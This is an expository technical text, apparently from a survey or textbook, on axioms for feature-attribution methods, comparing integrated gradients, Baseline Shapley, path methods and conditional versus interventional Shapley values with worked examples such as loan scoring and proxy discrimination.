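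| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | fails | satisfies |
| LIME | not guaranteed | satisfies |
| Deconvolution, guided back-propagation | fails | fails |
| DeepLift | satisfies in networks that don't multiply signals together | fails |
| ε-LRP, in ReLU networks | fails | satisfies |

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed to satisfy both axioms, is a subject of the next section.

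They want implementation invariance because large networks usually have more weights than they need. Many settings of the weights then give the same function, and training may arrive at any of them depending on the random starting point. They consider it undesirable for an explanation to depend on which setting training reaches. Interventional Shapley values satisfy the axiom automatically, as they did for the two circuits in the previous section. Janzing and colleagues remark that the axiom is pointless when it refers to functions instead of algorithms, since two functions that always agree are the same function.

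### Completeness, linearity and symmetry

Three further axioms concern how a method divides the credit. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x, x', f) = f(x) - f(x').$$

When the comparison is with a group of cases, the group's average output replaces $f(x')$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, so that an attribution of −4 means the feature accounts for a fall of 4 in the output. This matters most when people use the model's score itself, as when an insurer uses a model to set premiums.

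Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, $a f_1 + b f_2$, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, if a lender averages two scoring formulas, the attributions for the combined formula must be the average of the attributions for the original two. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes attribution as a kind of forced linearisation of a function, which should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has.

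Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the model's output. The symmetry axiom requires such features to get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Suppose the comparison is instead with each feature's average, and a model adds two features that are each 1 or 2. Both are 2 in the input being explained. If the first feature averages 1.3 and the second 1.6, their attributions are 0.7 and 0.4, although they play the same role in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, because a value further from its average does contribute more to an unusual result.

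Sundararajan and colleagues observe that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). The proof takes two lines if features that do not change get no credit. When $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, every other term in the sum is zero, so

$$\phi_i = \sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x') \neq 0.$$

Completeness alone does not guarantee Sensitivity(a). A rule that always attributed the whole change in output to the first feature would be complete, but it would break Sensitivity(a) whenever changing only the second feature changed the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline avoid this problem because they give unchanged features zero attribution.

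Completeness and Sensitivity(b) together require that if a function uses only one feature, that feature gets the entire change in output and the others get zero. Linearity extends this result to any sum of one-feature functions, so methods that satisfy all three axioms can disagree only where features interact. The loan score is such a sum, so all of these methods give the refused applicant −4 for income and +1 for savings when the baseline is the average applicant.

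Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for smooth, nearly linear models, the three axioms and a continuity condition force every method to give results close to gradient × input, with the input measured from the baseline. They conclude that completeness and Sensitivity(b) are too restrictive, and worry that the known defects of gradient × input may carry over to every method that satisfies these axioms. But it is hard to see what better answer the axioms exclude for a nearly linear model. Their bound on the distance from gradient × input is also loose for strongly curved models, where those defects do the most harm.

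### What the axiom leaves open

Neither part of the sensitivity axiom guarantees credit to every feature that the model uses. Consider an applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 2, compared with the average applicant, who has an income of 5 and savings of 1. Income's attribution is 2 × (5 − 5) = 0, even though income has the larger coefficient. This is consistent with Sensitivity(a), which doesn't apply because income equals its baseline value, and with Sensitivity(b), which only ever requires attributions to be zero. Janzing and colleagues accept this result on the grounds that a feature at its average contributes nothing to the prediction's distance from the average. A lender therefore could not use this applicant's zero as evidence that income plays no part in its decisions.

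Sensitivity(a) also does not constrain comparisons in which several features change, as they do in most comparisons. The occlusion method resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records the change in the output. For the earlier classifier, which approves only people who are old and have high incomes, occlusion gives zero to both features when the input is someone young and poor and the baseline is someone the classifier approves. Occlusion still satisfies Sensitivity(a), because it gives the correct change whenever only one feature differs, but these two zeros violate completeness.

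The restriction to one feature affects what can be proved about new methods. The attributions in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) approximately add up to a change in the model's loss, but the method compares points that differ in many features, and the paper states that the sum doesn't establish Sensitivity(a). *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves Sensitivity(a) only for the direct component of its attributions, which reduces to ordinary integrated gradients when a single feature varies.

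The axiom also doesn't specify how much credit a feature should get. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which levels off without ever becoming flat. From the baseline 0 to the input 1, the output rises by about 0.993, but gradient × input gives only 0.034, about 3% of the change. This still meets the requirement because it isn't zero.

An extreme rule assigns 1 to every feature the model ever uses and 0 to all others. It satisfies both parts of the sensitivity axiom and implementation invariance, but gives every applicant the same attributions. Sensitivity is therefore most useful for rejecting methods, and a method must also satisfy completeness before we can learn much about a particular prediction from its attributions.

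### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

Authors use "sensitivity" in different ways. Janzing and colleagues, Taimeskhanov and Garreau, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) use it for part (b) alone, whereas *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* uses it for part (a) alone. A claim that a method "satisfies sensitivity" can therefore mean either that it gives nonzero attribution to a feature that changed the output (a) or that it gives zero attribution to a feature that never does (b).

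Sundararajan and Najmi call part (b) the dummy axiom, as do Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. Game theorists have a similar axiom for a null player, but it concerns the value function $v$ instead of the model $f$. In *Dimensions of Power* (2026), the axiom gives a player zero if adding that player never changes a coalition's value. The paper reserves "dummy player" for one who gets a non-zero constant. With a baseline or interventional value function, a feature that the model doesn't use is always a null player, so Shapley values give it zero. This doesn't hold for every value function, which is why *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) introduces a separate "functional null" axiom about the model itself.

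Ancona and colleagues introduced a measure of explanation quality with a similar name, sensitivity-n. It requires that the attributions of any $n$ features sum to the change in the output from removing them all together. If $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness. For smaller $n$, the condition can fail when features interact. In the moving company that hires only men who are good lifters, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, but removing either one changes the output by 1. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that no method satisfies the condition exactly for all $n$, so researchers measure how closely the summed attributions correlate with the output changes over random sets of features.

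Max-sensitivity concerns the stability of an explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by no more than a chosen distance $r$:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\|.$$

A low max-sensitivity is good, because users may distrust an explanation that changes a lot when the input barely changes. But Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation gets the best possible score, so they also measure how well the attributions predict changes in the output. The rule that gives 1 to every used feature would have a max-sensitivity of zero.

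## Which methods the axioms single out

Plain gradients fail Sensitivity(a), and DeepLift fails implementation invariance. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley are the two best-known methods that satisfy all the axioms discussed so far, but they can give different attributions for the same prediction. Several papers have tried to prove that only one method satisfies a short list of axioms. The early proofs had gaps, and the corrected versions need further axioms that not everyone will accept.

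### Integrated gradients

A gradient taken only at the input misses any change in the output that happened before the function went flat. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

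Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves.

The previous section used a network with one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Integrated gradients therefore gives an attribution of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output, while gradient × input gives 0. For the two networks that compute the same function but subtract 1 in different places, integrated gradients gives the same attributions, 1.5 and −0.5.

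Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. In the one-ReLU example, 5 points give an attribution of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although a highly non-linear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to roughly the change in the output, and if they don't, the analyst should use more points.

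The method has helped find faults in models. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine data on atoms with data on pairs of atoms.

Integrated gradients always gives zero attribution to a feature that equals its baseline value, because it multiplies by the difference between the two. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a black image is therefore a poor baseline for a model that recognises blackbirds. One remedy is to average the results from a black baseline and a white one.

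### Path methods and Friedman's theorem

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. A path method uses some curve $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $x'$ when $t = 0$ and reaches $x$ when $t = 1$:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt.$$

As the features move along the path, the formula assigns each feature the part of the output change caused by its own movement. For a smooth function, these parts add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so every path method is complete. Every path method also satisfies Sensitivity(b), as plain gradients do. It satisfies linearity because derivatives and integrals are linear.

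The choice of path matters when features interact. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, use the function $x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The attribution for $x_1$ is the area under the path and the attribution for $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so each feature gets 1/2. A path that runs along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ an attribution of 1.

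Path methods, like the axioms, come from cost sharing, where $x_i$ is participant $i$'s demand and $f(x)$ is the total cost. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that if the shares add up to the total cost and satisfy linearity and Sensitivity(b), the method must be a path method or an average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. These paths are monotone, meaning that no feature ever moves back towards its starting value.

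Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks, stating that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They then used symmetry to choose among the paths. Suppose two features have equal values at the start and end of a path, but one is larger than the other for part of it. For a function that treats the two features identically and changes only during that part, the path can give them unequal credit. They concluded that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, though they noted that an average over several paths can also preserve it.

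### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi use the name Baseline Shapley for Shapley values computed with a single baseline. Each ordering of the $d$ features gives a path from the baseline to the input that changes one feature at a time, along the edges of the box between them. Baseline Shapley averages the attributions from all $d!$ paths. Averaging Baseline Shapley over many baselines gives interventional Shapley values.

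The two methods are closely related. Suppose an analyst splits each feature's change into many small steps and treats every step as a separate player. Taking these steps in a random order then traces a path close to the straight line, and for smooth functions the Shapley values approach integrated gradients as the steps shrink.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* proves that the methods agree without any splitting exactly when the function is a sum of one-feature functions and products in which no feature appears more than once. The paper's example is a firm's bill for imported goods, which is amount × price × exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Integrated gradients and Baseline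 Shapley both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

The methods disagree about $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$, so the output equals $x_1$ all the way. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). For Baseline Shapley, changing either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and whichever feature joins second brings the whole increase of 1. Each feature therefore gets 1/2. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case with input (5, 1), but their own definition gives 1/2 each there too.)

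Neither answer is a mistake. A workshop with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. Integrated gradients credits the frame because a second frame would allow a second bicycle, while a fourth pair of wheels would not. Baseline Shapley credits both the frame and the wheels because a bicycle needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

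### Proportionality and demand monotonicity

The preference becomes easier to argue about once it is stated as an axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi identify one axiom that favours each method.

Demand monotonicity favours Baseline Shapley. It requires that, if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature with everything else fixed never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients breaks this rule in the workshop example. With three pairs of wheels and two frames, it gives the frames 2 and the wheels 0. With four frames, the wheels become the bottleneck, so they get 3 and the frames get 0. Baseline Shapley gives the frames 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

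With exactly three of each, integrated gradients is undefined, because the two features are equal along the whole path and the minimum has no gradient there. Sarpong and Commey describe the usual convention of ignoring such corners because the gradient exists almost everywhere on the path, but this doesn't help when the entire path runs along a corner. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a related result that in networks with ReLU or maximum units, there may be no limit on how fast integrated gradients changes as the input moves.

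Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, but baseline Shapley does not. The axiom requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, because $x_1$ adds 125 if it is introduced first and 215 if it is introduced second, and the method averages the two.

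Which axiom is more convincing depends on the features. Proportionality makes sense when several people put money into one fund, because their dollars are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning, and it is hard to apply to a model that uses income and age. Demand monotonicity suits a credit score that never falls as income rises, since a borrower would be puzzled if a higher income received a smaller attribution. But it does not constrain the attribution to a feature whose effect on the output changes direction.

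Practical limits often determine the choice of method before the axioms do. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so Baseline Shapley needs 10,000 model runs to follow a single feature order. Integrated gradients needs a few hundred gradient calls at most, but decision trees have no useful gradients. The lender's yes-or-no decision is flat except at the pass mark, so integrated gradients would give zero to both income and savings even though the decision changed.

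### Gaps in the uniqueness proofs

Lerma and Lucas found that symmetry does not single out the straight line. The axiom applies to two features only when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method could follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and still preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas regard such methods as artificial and see no reason to use them, but their existence contradicts the uniqueness claim. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a method with curved paths, still cites the claim.

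They also found a gap in Sundararajan and colleagues' proof of completeness, which assumes only that the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the gradient gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions with a limit on their steepness, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the steepness condition.

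The use of Friedman's theorem had a more serious problem. Lundstrom and colleagues list what the theorem assumes about cost sharing:

- The baseline is zero and the cost there is zero.
- The cost function is smooth.
- Higher demands never lower the cost.
- No participant's share is negative.

A neural network may not be differentiable everywhere, and its output can decrease as a feature increases. Negative attributions must therefore be allowed, which permits methods that the theorem excludes.

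Completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance allow methods that are not averages of monotone path methods. One example is a path method whose path doubles back. For the function $x_1 x_2$, the path starts at (0, 0), raises $x_1$ to 1, raises $x_2$ to 1, lowers $x_1$ to 0 and lowers $x_2$ to 0. It then raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 1 again, in that order. The output falls by 1 when $x_1$ goes down and rises by 1 each time $x_2$ goes up, so the attributions are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They add up to 1, as completeness requires. No average of monotone paths could give $x_1$ a negative attribution here, because raising $x_1$ never lowers the output.

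Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Only averages of monotone path methods satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b).

The proof for smooth models adds a linear function steep enough to make the output rise with every feature, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. The axioms already fix the linear function's attributions, and linearity allows them to be subtracted, which leaves those of the original model. The result extends to networks with ReLU and maximum units, as long as the attributions exist and the paths do not run along the corners.

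### Which characterisations now stand

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved several theorems that single out integrated gradients. One uses affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Under this axiom, a path method must use the same shape of path for every input and baseline, stretched to fit between them. This rules out the methods of Lerma and Lucas, which follow a straight line for some inputs and a curve for others.

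| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, Sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for very smooth models | A rule for products of powers, continuity under polynomial approximation |

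Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is at least as steep in one feature as in another throughout the box between baseline and input, the first feature gets at least as much credit per unit of change. In the cube example the output is always equally steep in both features, so they must get equal credit per unit. Integrated gradients gives each of them 36, whereas Baseline Shapley gives 34 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$. For networks with ReLUs, the theorem needs either the additional axiom of non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use derivatives.

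The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley gives half to each. Resetting either feature to zero would remove the whole output, which is a good reason to credit them equally, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive.

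Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier claimed that, given linearity, Sensitivity(b), symmetry and affine scale invariance, adding proportionality singles out integrated gradients and adding demand monotonicity singles out Baseline Shapley. Both claims depend on rewriting an attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this step fails for methods that give negative cost shares, so both results are safer with non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom.

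An analyst can use these theorems to see which axioms they would have to defend when choosing a method. The theorems don't establish that one method is best, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist. The choice of a straight-line path is also open to challenge. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once the path is fixed, only one way of dividing the credit satisfies its axioms. It replaces the hand-picked baseline and line with paths derived from a generative flow, a model that transforms one distribution of data into another.

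### The objection that there are many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi object that Shapley's uniqueness theorem only covers the step from the value function $v$ to the attributions, not how to get $v$ from the model. They list many ways researchers have defined $v$ and argue that the uniqueness result becomes meaningless because these give very different attributions.

Even a small choice, such as how to draw the reference values, can change the attributions. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always equal in the data, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the rest, and the input to explain is (1, 1). If the analyst takes both reference values from the same case, each feature gets 0.25. If she draws them separately, each gets 0.375, because the references now include the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Conditional value functions, which the next section covers, differ more,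 although they too satisfy all of Shapley's axioms for $v$.

Some methods that use Shapley's rule also lose its guarantees. Deep SHAP applies the rule to a network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP assigns 1/4 to each of them and 1/2 to $x_3$. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, Deep SHAP assigns 1/4 to each of those and 1/2 to $x_1$. Baseline Shapley assigns 1/3 to each feature in both cases.

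Sundararajan and Najmi address this by stating the axioms in terms of the model $f$ instead of $v$. This rules out most competing value functions but leaves the choice of baseline open. The refused applicant's attributions differ depending on whether the baseline is the average applicant or those who only just passed, but both sets are correct Baseline Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful, because a lender can choose a baseline that matches the applicant on features nobody can change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could alter.

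So the objection succeeds against anyone who cites Shapley's theorem as proof that an attribution is the only right one. But uniqueness still matters once the baseline is fixed, because a lender that commits in advance to a baseline and a set of axioms cannot report whichever division of the same score it prefers.

### Are the axioms too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau raise the opposite worry, that the axioms exclude too much. Their result, that attributions for nearly linear models must be close to gradient × input, starts by splitting a smooth model into its linear approximation at some point $x_0$ and a remainder $R$. By linearity, the attributions split in the same way. Completeness and Sensitivity(b) fix the attributions of the linear part, so

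$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. They then assume that the method is continuous: if no output of the model changes by more than some amount, the attributions change by at most $L$ times that amount. With $d$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the last term is no larger than $LdM/2$, where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, which is zero for a linear model.

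A defender of the axioms can accept this theorem but reject the conclusion, because agreement on nearly linear models is harmless and the bound is loose for curved ones. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their corners, but the bound grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original, because sharper corners have higher curvature.

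Their continuity condition also excludes integrated gradients. The output of the function $0.01 \sin(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2))$ always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its gradients along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 100 and −100, so integrated gradients gives the two features attributions of 100 and −100. Baseline Shapley keeps both attributions between −0.01 and 0.01. On nearly linear models, integrated gradients still comes close to gradient × input because the gradient hardly changes along the path, so the theorem's conclusion still holds there. But the example suggests that the axioms are too permissive rather than too strict, because they allow huge attributions for a model whose output barely changes.

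As an alternative, Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and build attributions up from indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Sums of these can approximate any continuous model. The analyst decides what credit each feature deserves for a single box, and linearity extends that decision to the whole model. In their two-feature example, a feature gets credit if its value lies within the box's range for that feature, and the credit is larger when the box is wide in the other direction. Adding up the boxes gives

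$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\, dy.$$

Each attribution is the model's average output when one feature is fixed and the other varies evenly between 0 and 1.

This rule breaks Sensitivity(b) for the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, because it gives the unused $x_2$ an attribution of 1/2. Subtracting the model's overall average output reduces that attribution to zero. The framework permits this because the analyst may choose any weighting of the model's outputs for each feature, and Baseline Shapley is one such weighting. But nothing in the framework favours a weighting that gives unused features zero, so an analyst who wants that property has to add Sensitivity(b) back as a condition.

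## Intervening or conditioning: when an unused feature gets credit

Most of the argument about value functions is over how to fill in the absent features. The interventional version ignores the known values, while the conditional version takes them into account. When features are correlated, conditioning can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Some researchers see this as a plain error, and others as a good reason to condition.

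### A model with a duplicated feature

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that takes two inputs and returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the rest. The input to explain is (1, 1). Its output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 1/2.

Conditioning on $x_2 = 1$ means looking only at cases where $x_2$ is 1. In all of them $x_1$ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Intervening sets $x_2$ to 1 but lets $x_1$ vary as usual, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

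| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With the conditional values, whichever feature joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/4. With the interventional values, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ never adds anything, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0.

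Conditioning therefore violates Sensitivity(b), the rule that an unused feature gets zero attribution. An auditor who sees a non-zero conditional attribution can't infer that the model uses the feature. The feature the model uses also loses half its credit.

### Why Shapley's axioms allow this

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, even though they satisfy Shapley's axiom that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

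The axiom applies to the value function $v$, not to the model $f$. In the example, $f$ ignores $x_2$, but the conditional $v$ rises from 1/2 to 1 when $x_2$ becomes known, so $x_2$ is a useful player in the game that $v$ defines. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Shapley's theorem still holds, but that people who explain models care about sensitivity for $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same diagnosis. Shapley's games had no data distribution, and once $v$ depends on the data as well as the model, a property of the model need not carry over to $v$.

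Features that the model does use can be affected too. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $100x + y$ and the data consist of three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution to $y$ is about +16.1 at the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising $y$ raises the output, yet its attribution falls from positive to negative. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, which adds 100 to the output, so conditioning on $y = 0$ raises the expected output. A reader of these attributions could easily conclude that raising $y$ lowers the model's output.

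### How much credit an unused feature gets

For a linear model with two features, Rozenfeld gives a formula. Let $f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, and measure both features in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation $\rho$. Suppose also that the average of one feature changes in a straight line with the other, as it does in normally distributed data. Somebody who knows only $x_1$ then expects $x_2$ to be $\rho x_1$, so the value function is

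$$v(\varnothing) = \beta_0, \qquad v(\{1\}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 \rho x_1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \beta_0 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_1 \rho x_2.$$

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_1 x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_2 x_1.$$

The first term is the interventional attribution. If the model doesn't use $x_1$, then $\beta_1 = 0$ and only the last term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_2 x_1$, remains, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\beta_2$ is the other feature's coefficient.

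Suppose the lender's files contain shoe sizes, which the score ignores. Shoe size has a correlation of 0.4 with income, savings are unrelated to both, and each standard deviation of income adds 4 points to the score. If an applicant's feet are one standard deviation above average, conditioning gives shoe size 0.4/2 × 4 = 0.8 points and gives income 0.8 points less than intervening would. If this applicant's income is average, its attribution is −0.8, because we would expect someone with feet that large to earn more.

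Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, measured the effect across whole datasets. His model was $2x_1 + x_3$, and an unused feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. He scored each feature by its share of the model's output variance, which totals 5. Intervening gives $x_1$ a share of 4 and $x_2$ nothing, while conditioning gives them 2.72 and 1.28. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, the conditional method found $x_2$ significant every time. The interventional method found it significant in 5% of them, about the false-alarm rate expected from a 95% confidence interval.

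### Tests on simulated and real data

Janzing and colleagues compared the two approaches on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. They simulated correlated, normally distributed features with random coefficients, but set the coefficient to zero for one feature out of three, or for three out of ten. Over 1,000 runs, the interventional values were closer to the true contributions than the conditional values were, and were most precise for the unused features.

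They also ran a test on real data, using 10,299 smartphone sensor records of people's movements. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained the prediction for a random record. The conditional values were again less accurate than the interventional ones.

These tests could hardly have come out otherwise, because for a linear model the interventional Shapley value is the coefficient times the distance from the average, the shortcut that gave −4 and +1 for the refused applicant. Any error in the interventional values was therefore sampling noise, whereas the "error" in the conditional values included the difference between the two definitions. The tests show that this difference is noticeable in ordinary sensor data, but they can't show which definition is right.

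Sundararajan and Najmi's test only checks whether unused features get credit, so it needs no such yardstick. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used Lasso, a fitting method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the model kept only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. When they explained the predictions for 20 patients, conditioning gave credit to the seven unused features, including sex, while baseline Shapley gave them none.

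An unused feature can also get credit because the dataset has too few matching patients. Sundararajan and Najmi computed the conditional averages from patients who exactly matched the one being explained, and a small dataset may have no such patients. Suppose every value in a patient's record is unique to her. Fixing any one feature then leaves only her, so whichever feature joins first gets the whole difference between her prediction and the average. Averaging over all orders gives the ten features equal attributions, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the data would produce this result. Counting near matches helps, but they found that the attributions changed with the definition of "near", and they saw no clear way to choose one. Their study is therefore partly evidence against a crude way of estimating conditional averages. But Gnasso could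 calculate the exact conditional values in his simulation, and the unused feature still got credit.

### The case for conditioning

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with the conditional value function. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they simplified the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which turned the value function into the interventional one.

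From this point of view, the interventional values are a poor approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They extended SHAP's estimation method to dependent features and report that their version came closer to the true Shapley values in several examples. The "true" values are the conditional ones, so this comparison has the same limitation as the tests by Janzing and colleagues, but it favours the conditional values instead of the interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues reply that SHAP's shortcut had accidentally produced the right quantity, and that approximating the conditional values better makes the software worse.

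Frye, Rowat and Feige give a reason to use conditional values in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. With interventional values, marital status mattered more than the person's relationship to the rest of the household. Conditioning gave the two features equal credit because they are so correlated that either one can nearly be inferred from the other. Frye and colleagues think the equal split is correct, since both features carry the same information about the prediction. They also object that intervening produces impossible people, such as husbands who have never married, which the next section covers.

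The equal split is an improvement for someone deciding which questions to put on a form, because it shows that marital status and relationship are nearly interchangeable. But it no longer shows which of the two columns the network relies on, so it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know that.

### Proxies and indirect influence

The strongest reason for crediting unused features is to detect indirect discrimination. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so excluded Black applicants. A model can do the same by using postcodes, without using race. Intervening gives race an attribution of zero, because changing the entry for race doesn't change the score. Conditioning gives race credit, because knowing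 it helps to predict the postcode and therefore the score. On this view, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to earlier work on auditing models for indirect influence, the credit is a sign that the model uses a proxy for race.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the effect with a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, conditioning gave it credit and reduced the importance of the other features, while intervening gave it zero credit. They suggest that conditional values could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature.

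Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite conclusion. If a fairness rule forbids the use of a feature such as race, conditional attribution may make a model that complies appear to violate it. Conditional attribution can support either conclusion because it mixes whether the model uses race with whether its scores differ by race, and an auditor needs to keep these two facts apart.

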